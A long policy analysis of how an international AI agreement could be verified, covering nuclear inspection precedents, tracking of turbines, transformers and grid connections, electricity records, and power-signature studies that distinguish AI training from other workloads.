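Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, is a more encouraging case. Construction began in 2006. Western intelligence services discovered the plant, and Iran disclosed it to the IAEA in September 2009, two years before enrichment started there. The intelligence services may have known for some time, since President Obama said the United States had been watching the site.

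Richelson's *Underground Facilities* places Fordow in a long series of underground sites, some real and some only alleged. The Hindu reports that American agencies have tried to detect and monitor more than 10,000 such sites worldwide. Because there are so many, a verifier who found an unexplained tunnel would still have to show that it held computers rather than missiles or a command post.

None of these discoveries came from routine inspection. Baker considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable, because the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding undeclared plants. The record includes only the programmes that were discovered. Baker expects that few others remain secret, partly because states that build nuclear weapons to deter their rivals have a reason to announce them. A state that had secretly trained a powerful model might have no such reason to announce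 it.

Nuclear inspectors also have advantages that a verifier of an AI agreement would lack. At three suspected sites in Iran, the IAEA took samples and found man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Computing leaves no comparable residue. If an operator removed the chips in advance, inspectors could find only the cooling and electrical equipment, which would be harder to remove but also has innocent uses. An undeclared nuclear plant is also suspicious because states generally have no peaceful reason to hide one, whereas thousands of companies have ordinary reasons to run a data centre.

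The timing is also less favourable for AI verification than for nuclear verification. If a verifier discovered a site like Google's in Omaha three years after work began, which is how long the IAEA took to discover Fordow, the first building would already have been running for about seven months, long enough for two 100-day training runs.

The IAEA also keeps accounts of nuclear material that can reveal hidden activity. Its first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Chip records would serve the same purpose in an AI agreement. Searches for hidden nuclear sites have had the support of material accounts, so a search for hidden AI sites without chip records would probably be less effective.

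### Inspecting every large power user

Inspectors could find a data centre disguised as a factory by going inside. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure that nobody has secretly converted one. This is a good idea because rows of server racks look nothing like a smelter, so inspectors would not need to examine any software. An operator could bury the power lines that reveal a large site, but Scher and colleagues point out that the work would take a long time and be visible from above.

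Finding the right buildings is harder than recognising what is in them. Scher and colleagues rate inspections as very useful for clusters as small as 100 H100-equivalents, but power monitoring as useful only for clusters of 10,000 or more. To find smaller clusters, inspectors would need a lead from another source.

Smelters are also not the only large power users. Koopmanschap and Barten mention chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital and university campuses, all of which draw power around the clock. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some with capacities of up to 500 MW. Visiting hundreds of sites may be feasible, since the IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. But the main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow set annual quotas of only 10 to 28 inspections. At 28 a year, inspecting the American cryptocurrency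 mines would take nearly five years, and an operator could convert a building after the inspectors had left.

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires states to register their AI clusters and open them to inspection, but a smelter would not be on the register. To enter one, inspectors would also need an unusual right, the challenge inspection, which lets one state demand access to a suspicious site in another. The draft provides for these inspections, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

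The closest nuclear precedent is the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that dozens of states accepted after the discoveries in Iraq. It gives the IAEA access to many nuclear-related places at 24 hours' notice and, with conditions, to any other location in the country. At those other locations, inspectors must first take environmental samples, and may look around and use other instruments only if the samples do not resolve the question. A state that cannot provide access may offer a neighbouring location or another way to answer the question.

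An AI agreement could not simply copy these terms. Inspectors would have nothing to sample and would learn very little from a neighbouring building, so they would need the right to look inside from the start. States may resist such access. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in its first arms-limitation agreements with the United States because it feared espionage, and the two countries did not agree to inspections in an arms-limitation treaty until 1987. Even strong access rights can leave questions open for years. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with an Additional Protocol in force had undeclared nuclear activity.

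A tour of industrial power users would also miss any site that generates its own electricity on a military base. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a state could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts to a training run split among several sites, though not easily. They advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because inspectors would find it much harder to verify what happens there.

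## Tracking transformers, turbines, cooling equipment and grid connections

A state that hides a data centre from satellites and inspectors still has to equip it. Besides chips, the site needs power and cooling, and the companies that provide them know who their customers are. Their records could lead a verifier to the site years before it starts operating.

### What a large site needs besides chips

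Most data centres get their electricity through a grid connection, which is both a physical link to the power network and permission from the network's operator to draw a certain amount of power. Large sites take their power at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage in steps to a level that servers can use, and switchgear (heavy switches and circuit breakers) directs the current and cuts it off when there is a fault. A data centre operator who cannot get a connection, or does not want to wait for one, can generate power on site, usually with gas turbines.

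The heat then has to leave the building. Chillers are large refrigeration machines that cool the water or air inside, and fans or cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The newest AI servers pack chips so densely that liquid must carry the heat directly from the chips. If the grid fails, batteries take over at once, and diesel generators start soon afterwards.

Transformers, turbines, cooling equipment and grid connections are cheap compared with the chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that servers and other IT equipment account for about 80 percent of a data centre's capital cost. The building, power equipment and cooling make up the rest. A state that could afford the chips could therefore afford to overpay for a second-hand turbine, or to buy a factory for its grid connection.

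### Gas turbines and on-site power

Large gas turbines come from fewer companies than any of the other equipment. Siemens Energy of Germany, GE Vernova of the United States and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan control more than 70 percent of production, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body with 32 member countries, estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that the leading makers can produce 50 to 60 GW of turbines a year. Its figures imply that customers ordered roughly 130 GW in 2025.

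GE Vernova reported that its gas turbine orders and reservations grew from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that they had reached 116 GW by mid-2026 and that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* reports that the company plans to make 24 GW a year by 2028. Even at that rate, the 116 GW would take nearly five years to fill.

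Data centres are a minority of turbine customers. American buyers ordered about 54 GW of turbines in 2025, and the IEA could link only about 10 percent of that directly to data centres, or about 4 percent of orders worldwide. Another 24 GW was ordered for states that have many data centres or are quickly gaining them, but power companies there also serve homes and factories. Even with a detailed database of orders, the IEA could not tell how much of that 24 GW was due to data centres.

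An operator in a hurry would probably avoid the largest turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that American operators typically need one to two years to obtain on-site power, while turbines of 50 MW or more now take two to three years or longer to arrive. Aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from jet engines, are smaller and start quickly. They made up 61 of the 113 turbines ordered from GE Vernova in the second quarter of 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Other companies also sell small turbines. JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes’ Attention on Data Centers* describes an order for ten 28.3 MW machines, with the first deliveries due in 2027.

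Power plants next to data centres are easy to see. Developers plan more than 100 GW of gas plants to supply data centres directly, with only about 13 GW of that outside the United States. The IEA tracked 63 of these plants in satellite images and found that three-quarters of their capacity had not reached site preparation by February 2026. However, the analysts knew where to look because a public database had already listed the plants.

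### Transformers and switchgear

Large transformers come from many more companies. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova all make them, as do several South Korean and Chinese manufacturers. Estimates of the waiting time differ, probably because they cover different sizes and regions:

- The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives an American average of 128 weeks, and three to five years for the biggest units.
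- Rystad Energy's *Demand surges, supply strains* (2026) puts waits at more than 160 weeks.
- Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest.
- The IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* reports waits of up to four years for large units, twice as long as in 2021.

All four put the wait for the largest transformers at two years or more. Buyers also face long waits for switchgear, which is made by companies such as Schneider Electric of France and ABB of Switzerland. The Next Web reports that some suppliers have little left to sell before 2029.

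Data centres are taking a growing share of this equipment. GE Vernova officials said that data centres bought more electrical equipment from the company in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Storrow, 2026, *Data centers order more power equipment than ever before*). The newsletter Briefs reports that data centres accounted for 10 percent of sales at Prolec GE, GE Vernova's transformer business, in 2024 and were expected to account for 20 percent in 2025. Other customers, such as power companies and factories, would still account for about 80 percent.

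### Grid connections as evidence

An application for a grid connection is more informative than an order for a transformer because it gives the site's location and the amount of power requested. Before approving a large connection, the grid operator studies whether the network can carry the load. If verifiers could read these applications, they would often learn of a site long before construction, since the IEA finds that connections take five to ten years in many places.

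Most applications for grid connections may never lead to a finished project. The grid operator in Texas had 63 GW of large electricity users waiting for a connection in December 2024, about three-quarters of them data centres. By January 2026 the figure had passed 230 GW, although the state's record demand is 85 GW. The IEA expects only a limited and uncertain share of such projects to be built. Many grid operators are starting to require larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, which should make the queues shorter and more reliable as evidence.

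Some real sites also bypass the queue for grid connections. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, had 147 MW of power for its first phase within 13 months, partly from gas turbines. They note that officials in the United Arab Emirates can tell the state-owned power companies to serve AI projects first. A government with this control could move a secret site to the front of the queue and leave it out of the records. The records would belong to the state under suspicion, so a verifier would need some way to check them.

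### Cooling and backup equipment

Sales of chillers and diesel generators are poor evidence that someone is building an AI data center. Carrier and Trane in the United States and Daikin in Japan supply chillers for all kinds of large buildings, and Caterpillar and Cummins sell generators to much the same customers.

Liquid cooling is more specific to AI. A rack, or cabinet of servers, drew about 13 kW with Nvidia's 2020 chips and draws about 130 kW with its Blackwell chips. Nvidia has announced racks of 600 kW. The IEA expects racks this dense to need liquid cooling and to create a strong incentive to switch from the usual 400-volt alternating current to 800-volt direct current. Few ordinary buildings would use this equipment, and operators will probably have to replace much of it as racks become denser. Its sales would be worth tracking, but an operator could avoid buying it by using older,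 air-cooled chips and accepting a larger building and a higher electricity bill.

### China's supply of power and equipment

Equipment shortages are mostly a problem outside China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and judge that it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce. It also has its own makers of transformers, such as TBEA, and turbines, such as Dongfang Electric. Chinese data centres rarely need their own gas plants because the grid can supply them, largely from coal. A verifier who tracked only Western turbine sales would learn very little about sites in China.

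China also dominates the supply of several materials and parts that new data centres in other countries need. The IEA estimates that it has about 99 percent of the manufacturing capacity for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the usual type for storing power at a fixed site. It also refines 99 percent of the world's gallium, which goes into some of the electronics that adjust the voltage for the chips, and supplies about half of the silicon carbide electronics used for similar purposes. China could use this position to track or restrict construction abroad, as the Netherlands can with ASML's lithography machines, but other states could not use it to track construction in China.

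### A 100 MW site compared with a year's output

A site that draws 100 MW could run roughly 60,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on how much power goes to cooling. Those chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, which even the loosest of the proposed bans would prohibit, in 290 to 460 days.

If the site generated its own power, it would need spare turbines to cover repairs and breakdowns. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. At that ratio, this 100 MW site would need 130 to 170 MW, or five or six turbines like those Baker Hughes is supplying, though a small site might need a somewhat larger margin. Makers rate transformers in volt-amperes, which are roughly equal to watts, so the site needs about 200 MVA of transformers, assuming a complete spare set. The table compares these needs with world figures.

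| Equipment | Needed for the site | World figure | Site's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | Up to 100 MW | 25 GW a year, the most that memory production can support | Up to 0.4% |
| Gas turbines | 130 to 170 MW | 50 to 60 GW a year from the leading makers | 0.2 to 0.3% |
| Large transformers | 200 MVA | Nearly 200 GVA a year of new factory capacity in 2026 alone | About 0.1% of the new capacity, and less of total output |
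| Grid connection | 100 MW | More than 2,500 GW of projects in queues | 0.004% |

The figures for servers and turbines come from the IEA, and the figure for transformers comes from Rystad Energy. The figure for grid connection queues comes from the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* and includes power plants and batteries as well as data centres. There is no comparable world figure for cooling, but four towers like those at Google's Omaha site, which remove about 30 MW each, would be enough.

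The site also takes a tiny share of the world's AI servers, but chips are still easier to account for because nearly all of them should end up in data centres that run AI. A register that located 99 percent of a year's AI servers would miss enough servers to fill two or three such sites, and the verifier would have good reason to look for them. If 1 percent of the year's turbines were missing, they would most likely be in an ordinary power plant that nobody had recorded.

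### How the control points compare

A control point is a stage in the supply chain where someone could track or stop a purchase. The next table compares the equipment with AI chips on four features of a good control point. The tracing entries are rough judgements because no agreement has tried to trace this equipment.

| Item | How few suppliers | Specific to AI | Traceable after sale | Bought anew for new chips |
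|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Very few at several steps | Almost entirely | Only with a register, because chips are small and easy to smuggle | Yes |
| Large gas turbines | Three make over 70% | No | Fairly well | No |
| Small turbines and gas engines | More | No | Poorly | No |
| Large transformers | Many | No | Fairly well | Seldom |
| Switchgear | Many | No | Poorly | Seldom |
| Grid connection | Usually one network operator per area | No | Well, since it stays in one place | Only if the site needs more power |
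| Chillers and cooling towers | Many | No | Poorly | Sometimes |
| Liquid cooling and rack power supplies | Many | Largely | Poorly | Often |
| Diesel generators and batteries | Many, but most batteries come from China | No | Poorly | Seldom |

Large turbines are the closest to chips in number of makers, and they may be easier to trace. GE Vernova's order book includes maintenance for existing customers, according to Fortune, so the company should know where many of its machines are. Large transformers are also fairly easy to trace, because manufacturers build them to order and moving one is a major operation.

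Tracking transformers and grid connections can also miss chip upgrades, a less obvious weakness shown in the last column. Operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, so a chip register would get new information about a site each time, but a transformer can last for decades. An operator could match the tenfold gain that Epoch AI projects at Omaha by putting newer chips into an existing building, without ordering a new transformer or a larger grid connection.

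### Shortages and records

Supporters of tracking this equipment can argue that it is large, that buyers wait years for it, and that supply grows slowly. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a verifier could learn of a project earlier from a transformer order than from a chip delivery. Very large projects would also be hard to equip unnoticed, since a 5 GW site with its own gas plant would take 11 to 17 percent of a year's turbine production.

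Long queues for equipment reflect a shortage that slows every buyer, whether they are building a hospital or an illegal data centre. To learn who is building what, a verifier needs a record of the buyer, the site and any later resale. Turbine makers now publish order totals, which give almost no information about individual sites. A treaty could require the three main makers to report each sale, which seems practical because there are so few of them. Doing the same for transformers would take reports from many companies in many countries, including China.

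The shortage may make the records harder to interpret. The IEA finds that buyers are ordering early because they fear longer waits and higher prices, so some orders may not correspond to a definite project. The shortage should also ease as new factories open. A duty to report sales would still be useful then, but an agreement that relied on long waits to slow violators would be weaker.

### Equipment that is already installed

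Even a perfect record of new sales would miss equipment bought before the agreement. An aluminium smelter already has a large grid connection, transformers and switchgear, so an operator converting it would mainly need to add cooling and chips. Existing data centres offer even more room for new chips. According to the IEA, they used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 GW. A 100 MW site would be less than 0.2 percent of that, and an operator could make space for it by removing older servers.

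More used turbines may also come onto the market as data centres get grid connections. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that most operators regard on-site power as temporary. The largest data centre to rely mainly on its own generation, in Tennessee, started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines and cut back after it received a 150 MW grid connection.

Small sites hardly need any of the scarce equipment. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could run on the kind of power supply a hospital or modest factory already has, without a large transformer or a turbine. Equipment records would therefore do little to help enforce the stricter thresholds.

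For larger sites, a verifier could reduce the problem of old equipment by listing every big grid connection and power plant when the agreement begins, much as it would list existing chips. The list would show where a hidden data centre could get its power. The verifier would still have to send inspectors or study a site's electricity use to find out whether, for example, a listed smelter was still making aluminium.

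## Electricity use as a sign of an undeclared site

A utility meters every customer it bills, so it has a record of any data centre that buys power from its network, even one disguised as a smelter. A site that generates all its own power does not appear in these records. An undeclared data centre's record is hard to pick out from those of ordinary customers.

### What the meters record

The simplest clue is the size of the load. A 10 MW site uses as much electricity as 8,000 American homes. Another clue is the load's steadiness, measured by the load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. Parshall puts the load factor of a typical business at about 0.5, because it closes at night, while an AI cluster runs around the clock and comes close to 1. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, he found only 6 with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. Most of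 the 796 were university and public buildings, so the sample is a poor guide to factories.

The power used for training looks steady only when averaged over an hour or so. It swings because thousands of chips work in step and then pause together to exchange results or save their progress. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a site's power can fall from nearly full load to 20 or 25 percent within seconds and recover just as fast. Ordinary meters do not record these swings. About 85 percent of American commercial meters are smart meters, but they usually log only the energy used in each 15 minutes or hour. The three training jobs that Parshall studied had pulses 10 to 16 seconds apart, and detecting them requires a reading at least every 5 to 8 seconds.

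Parshall tested whether faster instruments could find the pulses further up the network. He added the power use of real training jobs, scaled to a 16-chip cluster, to recordings from the grids of two research campuses. Most commercial power lines have three live wires, called phases. His detector found the pulse in almost every hour when he put the whole cluster on one phase, but the pulse mostly disappeared among other loads when he spread the cluster evenly over all three. A careful operator would presumably spread it. He set the detector to allow about one false alarm per line per day. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, the lines that carry power from substations to neighbourhoods, so a national search at that setting would produce about 6 million false alarms a month.

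### Who would have to share the records

Utilities hold the customer readings, and grid operators hold those from high-voltage lines. Parshall assumes that the verifier can trust both. That is reasonable when a government polices its own companies, but in an agreement between rival states, the utilities answer to the state under suspicion. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a verifier could obtain grid data through espionage or measure the grid with its own devices. They cite economists who used electricity consumption to question China's growth figures, but finding one building takes far more detailed data than assessing a whole economy.

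An agreement could require states to hand over the meter readings of all large customers. A state that falsified them would have to do so consistently, because the power leaving a substation must equal what customers use plus line losses. Utilities call this comparison an energy balance and use it to detect theft. However, it reveals only unbilled electricity, so it would miss a hidden data centre that the state billed as a paper mill.

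An energy balance over a whole network is also imprecise. In Britain, losses are uncertain by 0.15 to 0.3 percent of the electricity distributed. On a network the size of British Columbia's, which sells about 53,000 GWh a year, the same uncertainty would be 9 to 18 MW, enough to conceal a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

### Traces that outsiders have measured

Large data centres already disturb the grids around them. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia caused data centres at about 60 connection points to switch to backup power, which cut demand on the grid by roughly 1.5 GW. Mughees and colleagues report that a similar fault in July 2026 cut demand by more than 3 GW, the largest such loss so far. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) mentions measurable disturbances in voltage and frequency on grids in Texas, the western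 states and the mid-Atlantic region.

A sudden loss of load doesn't identify a data centre, because other customers also disconnect after faults. When a fault in West Texas cut more than 1,500 MW of load in December 2022, oil and gas sites accounted for a substantial part of the loss. Even at a known data centre, the cause can be unclear. Albustami, Taha and colleagues (2026) show in *Data Center Load Reductions* that a pause in computing and a switch to backup power can produce identical readings at the grid connection after the first moments. The body that sets reliability rules for North American grids wants network owners to install faster recorders at computing sites. These would improve the data on known data centres, but a site disguised as a factory would not get one.

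A 2025 investigation by Dominion Energy, which supplies Northern Virginia, traced a grid oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second to a single data centre campus. But Dominion had precise instruments on its own network, and the campus was already a customer. An operator with several sites might also weaken such a signal. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) found in simulations that two data centres could partly cancel each other's effect on the grid if their loads swung out of step.

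Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons?*, looked for the effects of AI in public and commercial data, including measurements of household power quality from 72 American utilities. They compared areas near AI data centres with other areas, before and after companies released large models. They estimate that AI activity worsened nearby power quality by the equivalent of half an outage to one outage a year, and that it raised wholesale prices by up to 25 percent in the worst-affected zone of PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern states.

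A foreign government could repeat this analysis but would be unlikely to find a secret site that way. Golden and colleagues began with a commercial database of data centres and the release dates of known models. They could confirm training details for only four models. Without a list of sites, a verifier would see only a decline in power quality, which could have many causes. Where data centres had their own generation, the effect on power quality was reversed.

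### Hidden loads that utilities have found

Utilities that can read their own meters have found much smaller hidden loads. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that the thefts involved some 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kW, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and later compared their readings with those from about 9,000 points on its network. It credits the programme with cutting theft by more than 80 percent. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of homes whose electricity use averaged more than 3.8 kW, about three times the national average.

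These growers were stealing power or running a business from a house, so their electricity use did not match their accounts. An AI site that pays an industrial bill for an industrial load is harder to notice. For such cases, Parshall tried flagging any meter whose monthly energy use rose by at least 20 percent and stayed high for six months. This test flagged 17 of 804 meters, or 2 percent, when no AI load was added. It missed 17 to 26 percent of the AI loads he added, even though each was at least a fifth of the customer's normal use. Because the test depends on a rise, it would also miss a site that was already running when the records began.

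### Other loads that look the same

The table lists ordinary sites whose electricity use could resemble that of an AI cluster. Most entries come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the 235,000 figure comes from Parshall.

| H100-equivalents | Steady load | Sites with similar loads |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, 137 American cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants |
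| 1,000 | 1 MW | Up to 30,000 data centres worldwide, large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide, and many of the roughly 235,000 American sites that average more than 128 kW |

The data centre counts are from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who had only 70 percent confidence in their range for sites above 10 MW. The range is probably too low because many Chinese and company-owned sites are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten still relied on it in July 2026, although construction since 2023 must have raised the true number. Albustami and colleagues report that the Texas queue for large grid connections had grown to about 410 GW by March 2026, with about 87 percent of that for data centres. However, the queue lists planned projects, so it can't replace a count of finished sites.

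Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest sites in the table to tell from AI clusters. The US Energy Information Administration published the count of these mines in 2024. Their combined capacity is 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

Far fewer sites could hide the largest loads. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years, assuming they use faster 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the number of chips needed. To keep that load below a fifth of the host's total, the host would have to average about 150 MW or more. Inspectors could visit every American industrial site that large, since Parshall estimates that there are only about fifty, all in well-documented industries such as refining, steel and chemicals.

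### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose that a country has 3,000 industrial sites with large, steady loads, and that two of them are undeclared AI sites. A test of the electricity records catches 90 percent of AI sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. These numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured such a test on industrial sites. The chance that a flagged site is really an AI site is:

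chance that a flag is right = AI sites flagged ÷ (AI sites flagged + innocent sites flagged)

On average, the test would flag 1.8 AI sites and 150 other sites, so about 1 percent of the flagged sites would be AI sites. The table shows what happens if the verifier applies further tests with the same accuracy, each only to the sites that the previous test flagged.

| Tests applied | AI sites still flagged | Innocent sites still flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
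|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2,998 | 0.07% |
| One | 1.8 | 150 | 1.2% |
| Two | 1.6 | 7.5 | 18% |
| Three | 1.5 | 0.4 | 80% |

A second test would reduce the number of visits from about 152 to 9. At 28 inspections a year, the highest of the arms-treaty quotas, the visits would take about four months instead of more than five years. But the verifier would be more likely to miss a site. The chance of flagging both AI sites would fall from 81 to 66 percent, though the chance of flagging at least one would still be 96 percent.

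This improvement depends on the tests making unrelated mistakes. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of electricity. This assumption seems right for a paper mill but not for a cryptocurrency mine, which has both the steady load and the cooling equipment of a data centre. If 20 of the 150 innocent sites were mines and the second test flagged them all, about 26 innocent sites would remain flagged and only 6 percent of flags would be correct. A register of known mines would therefore help more than sharper satellite images.

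### Searching for sites of 100 kW

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a steady load of 100 kW would not stand out, because the United States has millions of mid-size commercial customers. Parshall's figures suggest that this is too pessimistic for a cluster with its own meter. If 0.8 percent of his 235,000 larger sites have very steady loads, as in his sample, only about 1,900 of them would resemble an AI cluster. But the sample included few factories, and an operator could hide the cluster's load by putting it behind the meter of a larger business.

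Probably more than a million customers worldwide use at least 100 kW. Suppose an operator divided the two 10 MW sites of the earlier example into 200 clusters of 100 kW and hid them among a million candidates. One test would flag 180 clusters and 50,000 innocent customers, so only 0.4 percent of flagged customers would be hidden clusters. Among customers flagged by both of two tests, the share would be 6 percent, and about 50 random visits to these customers would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster.

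Dividing a run among many sites thus gives inspectors more chances to find part of it, but a small run needs few sites. Under the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP, three clusters of 100 H100s each could complete an illegal run in about 100 days. In that case, one test would flag more than 18,000 innocent customers for every real cluster, and using two tests would still leave about 1,000 flagged.

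Parshall finds the same pattern for random inspections of businesses large enough to hide a 16-chip cluster. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 131 such clusters, and 2,649 inspections a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one within two years. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 clusters, and the same chance of finding one would require 24,112 inspections a year. The American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year, so a government could do that many in its own country, but no arms treaty has come close to that number. Parshall assumes that electricity records expose every cluster that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. If the records missed clusters at the rate his simple test does, the number of inspections would roughly double.

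Even a correct flag would not prove a violation, because a steady load of 10 MW is legal and the records don't show what the machines are doing. Electricity records are more useful for choosing which sites to inspect, and power companies already use them this way against theft. The Spanish utility Endesa made about 428,000 inspections in 2024 and found fraud in about 71,000, or one in six. Secret AI training is likely to be far rarer than theft, so inspectors looking for AI sites should expect a smaller share of their inspections to find a violation.

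## Telling training from other work with a power meter

Electricity records can help inspectors find a data centre, but a site permitted to run models might also be secretly training one. At a site they can enter, inspectors can measure power far more often than a utility does. Large training runs have a regular rhythm in their power use that most other work lacks, and a few readings per second are enough to detect it.

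### Where the rhythm comes from

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, every chip puts its own share of the data through the model (the forward pass) and then works backwards to find how each weight should change (the backward pass). The chips then exchange and average their results and update the weights, so they all begin the next step with the same model. They can't begin it until the slowest chip has finished.

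During training, power use falls each time the chips stop calculating to exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the power swings in a large training job occurred at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second (Hz). *EasyRider* (2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while communicating. The calculating phase usually fills 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*.

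*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that a year of Dominion's grid recordings contained a cycle of about 0.4 Hz. The cycle came from the data-center computers' workload, although it first looked like a grid stability fault.

Inference usually draws power less regularly than training. A server processes a user's prompt in a short burst of power, then generates the answer one word or word fragment at a time, which takes longer but draws less power. Requests arrive at different times and have different lengths, so the bursts don't line up. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create the facility-wide swings that training does.

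Inference sometimes produces a repeating power pattern too. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh et al., 2026) measured servers that always had a fixed number of requests in progress. The requests started and finished together, so the power use repeated with each new batch. Power did not fall to idle between batches, whereas it can between training steps, but a detector that looks only for repetition could confuse inference with training.

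### Four studies of detection

Four studies published between June and November 2026 tested whether a verifier could recognise training from power use. Rahman and Tajdari used sensors built into the chips (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the cables that power a chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated one meter for a whole site (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*). Kimpson also studied a single chip, looking for any work that the operator had not declared (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*).

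| Study | Sensor | Readings per second | Hardware | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | Inside each chip | 1 | Nine Nvidia models, up to 8 chips together | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | Probe on one chip's power cables | 10 million | One Nvidia H200 | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of 5 seconds |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, October | Meter for a whole site | 20 | None (simulation) | 200 five-minute traces of each kind per test, and some day-long ones |
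| Kimpson, November | Probe on one chip's power cables | 200,000 | One Nvidia H200 | 23.4 hours of long recordings |

### Readings from the chip's own sensors

Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use, during training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They used these readings to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. From 30-second recordings, it distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, and it wrongly classified about 3 percent of the other recordings as training.

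They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. It learned to recognise every disguise it had seen. To test it on new ones, they left one family of disguises at a time out of the classifier's training. Detection averaged 92.2 percent across the 20 families but fell to 42.6 percent for the hardest, in which the operator knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked and mixed a light form of training with a lot of inference.

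Training on several chips at once was much harder to disguise because the traffic between chips left additional traces. It was detected at least 99.6 percent of the time. This is encouraging because a large run needs thousands of chips, but the tests used no more than eight.

The chip's readings also pass through software that the operator controls. The operator could replace them with readings from a permitted job, and a better classifier would not solve this. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their result holds only if tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings. Their method is a form of chip-level evidence, so it can't replace that evidence when states distrust the chips.

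One advantage of measuring power from outside the computer is that it captures power use that the GPU's sensors miss. In a side experiment with a household smart plug on a desktop computer, some disguises kept the main processor busy. This raised the power that the GPU's sensors did not account for to between 180 and 230 W, compared with 68 to 80 W for ordinary AI and scientific work.

### A probe on the power cable

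Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe that senses the magnetic field around the cables, so the operator's software cannot change its readings. They recorded 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Accuracy was still about 95 percent when they kept only one reading in 256, so a verifier could use a much slower instrument.

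The clearest sign of training was the update of the weights at the end of each step. An update moves a lot of data through memory but requires comparatively little calculation, so the current drops briefly, in a pattern that inference doesn't produce.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent on the four models for which they give figures. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three, and it detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth disguise hid small updates in a lot of inference, and its detection rate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 88 percent.

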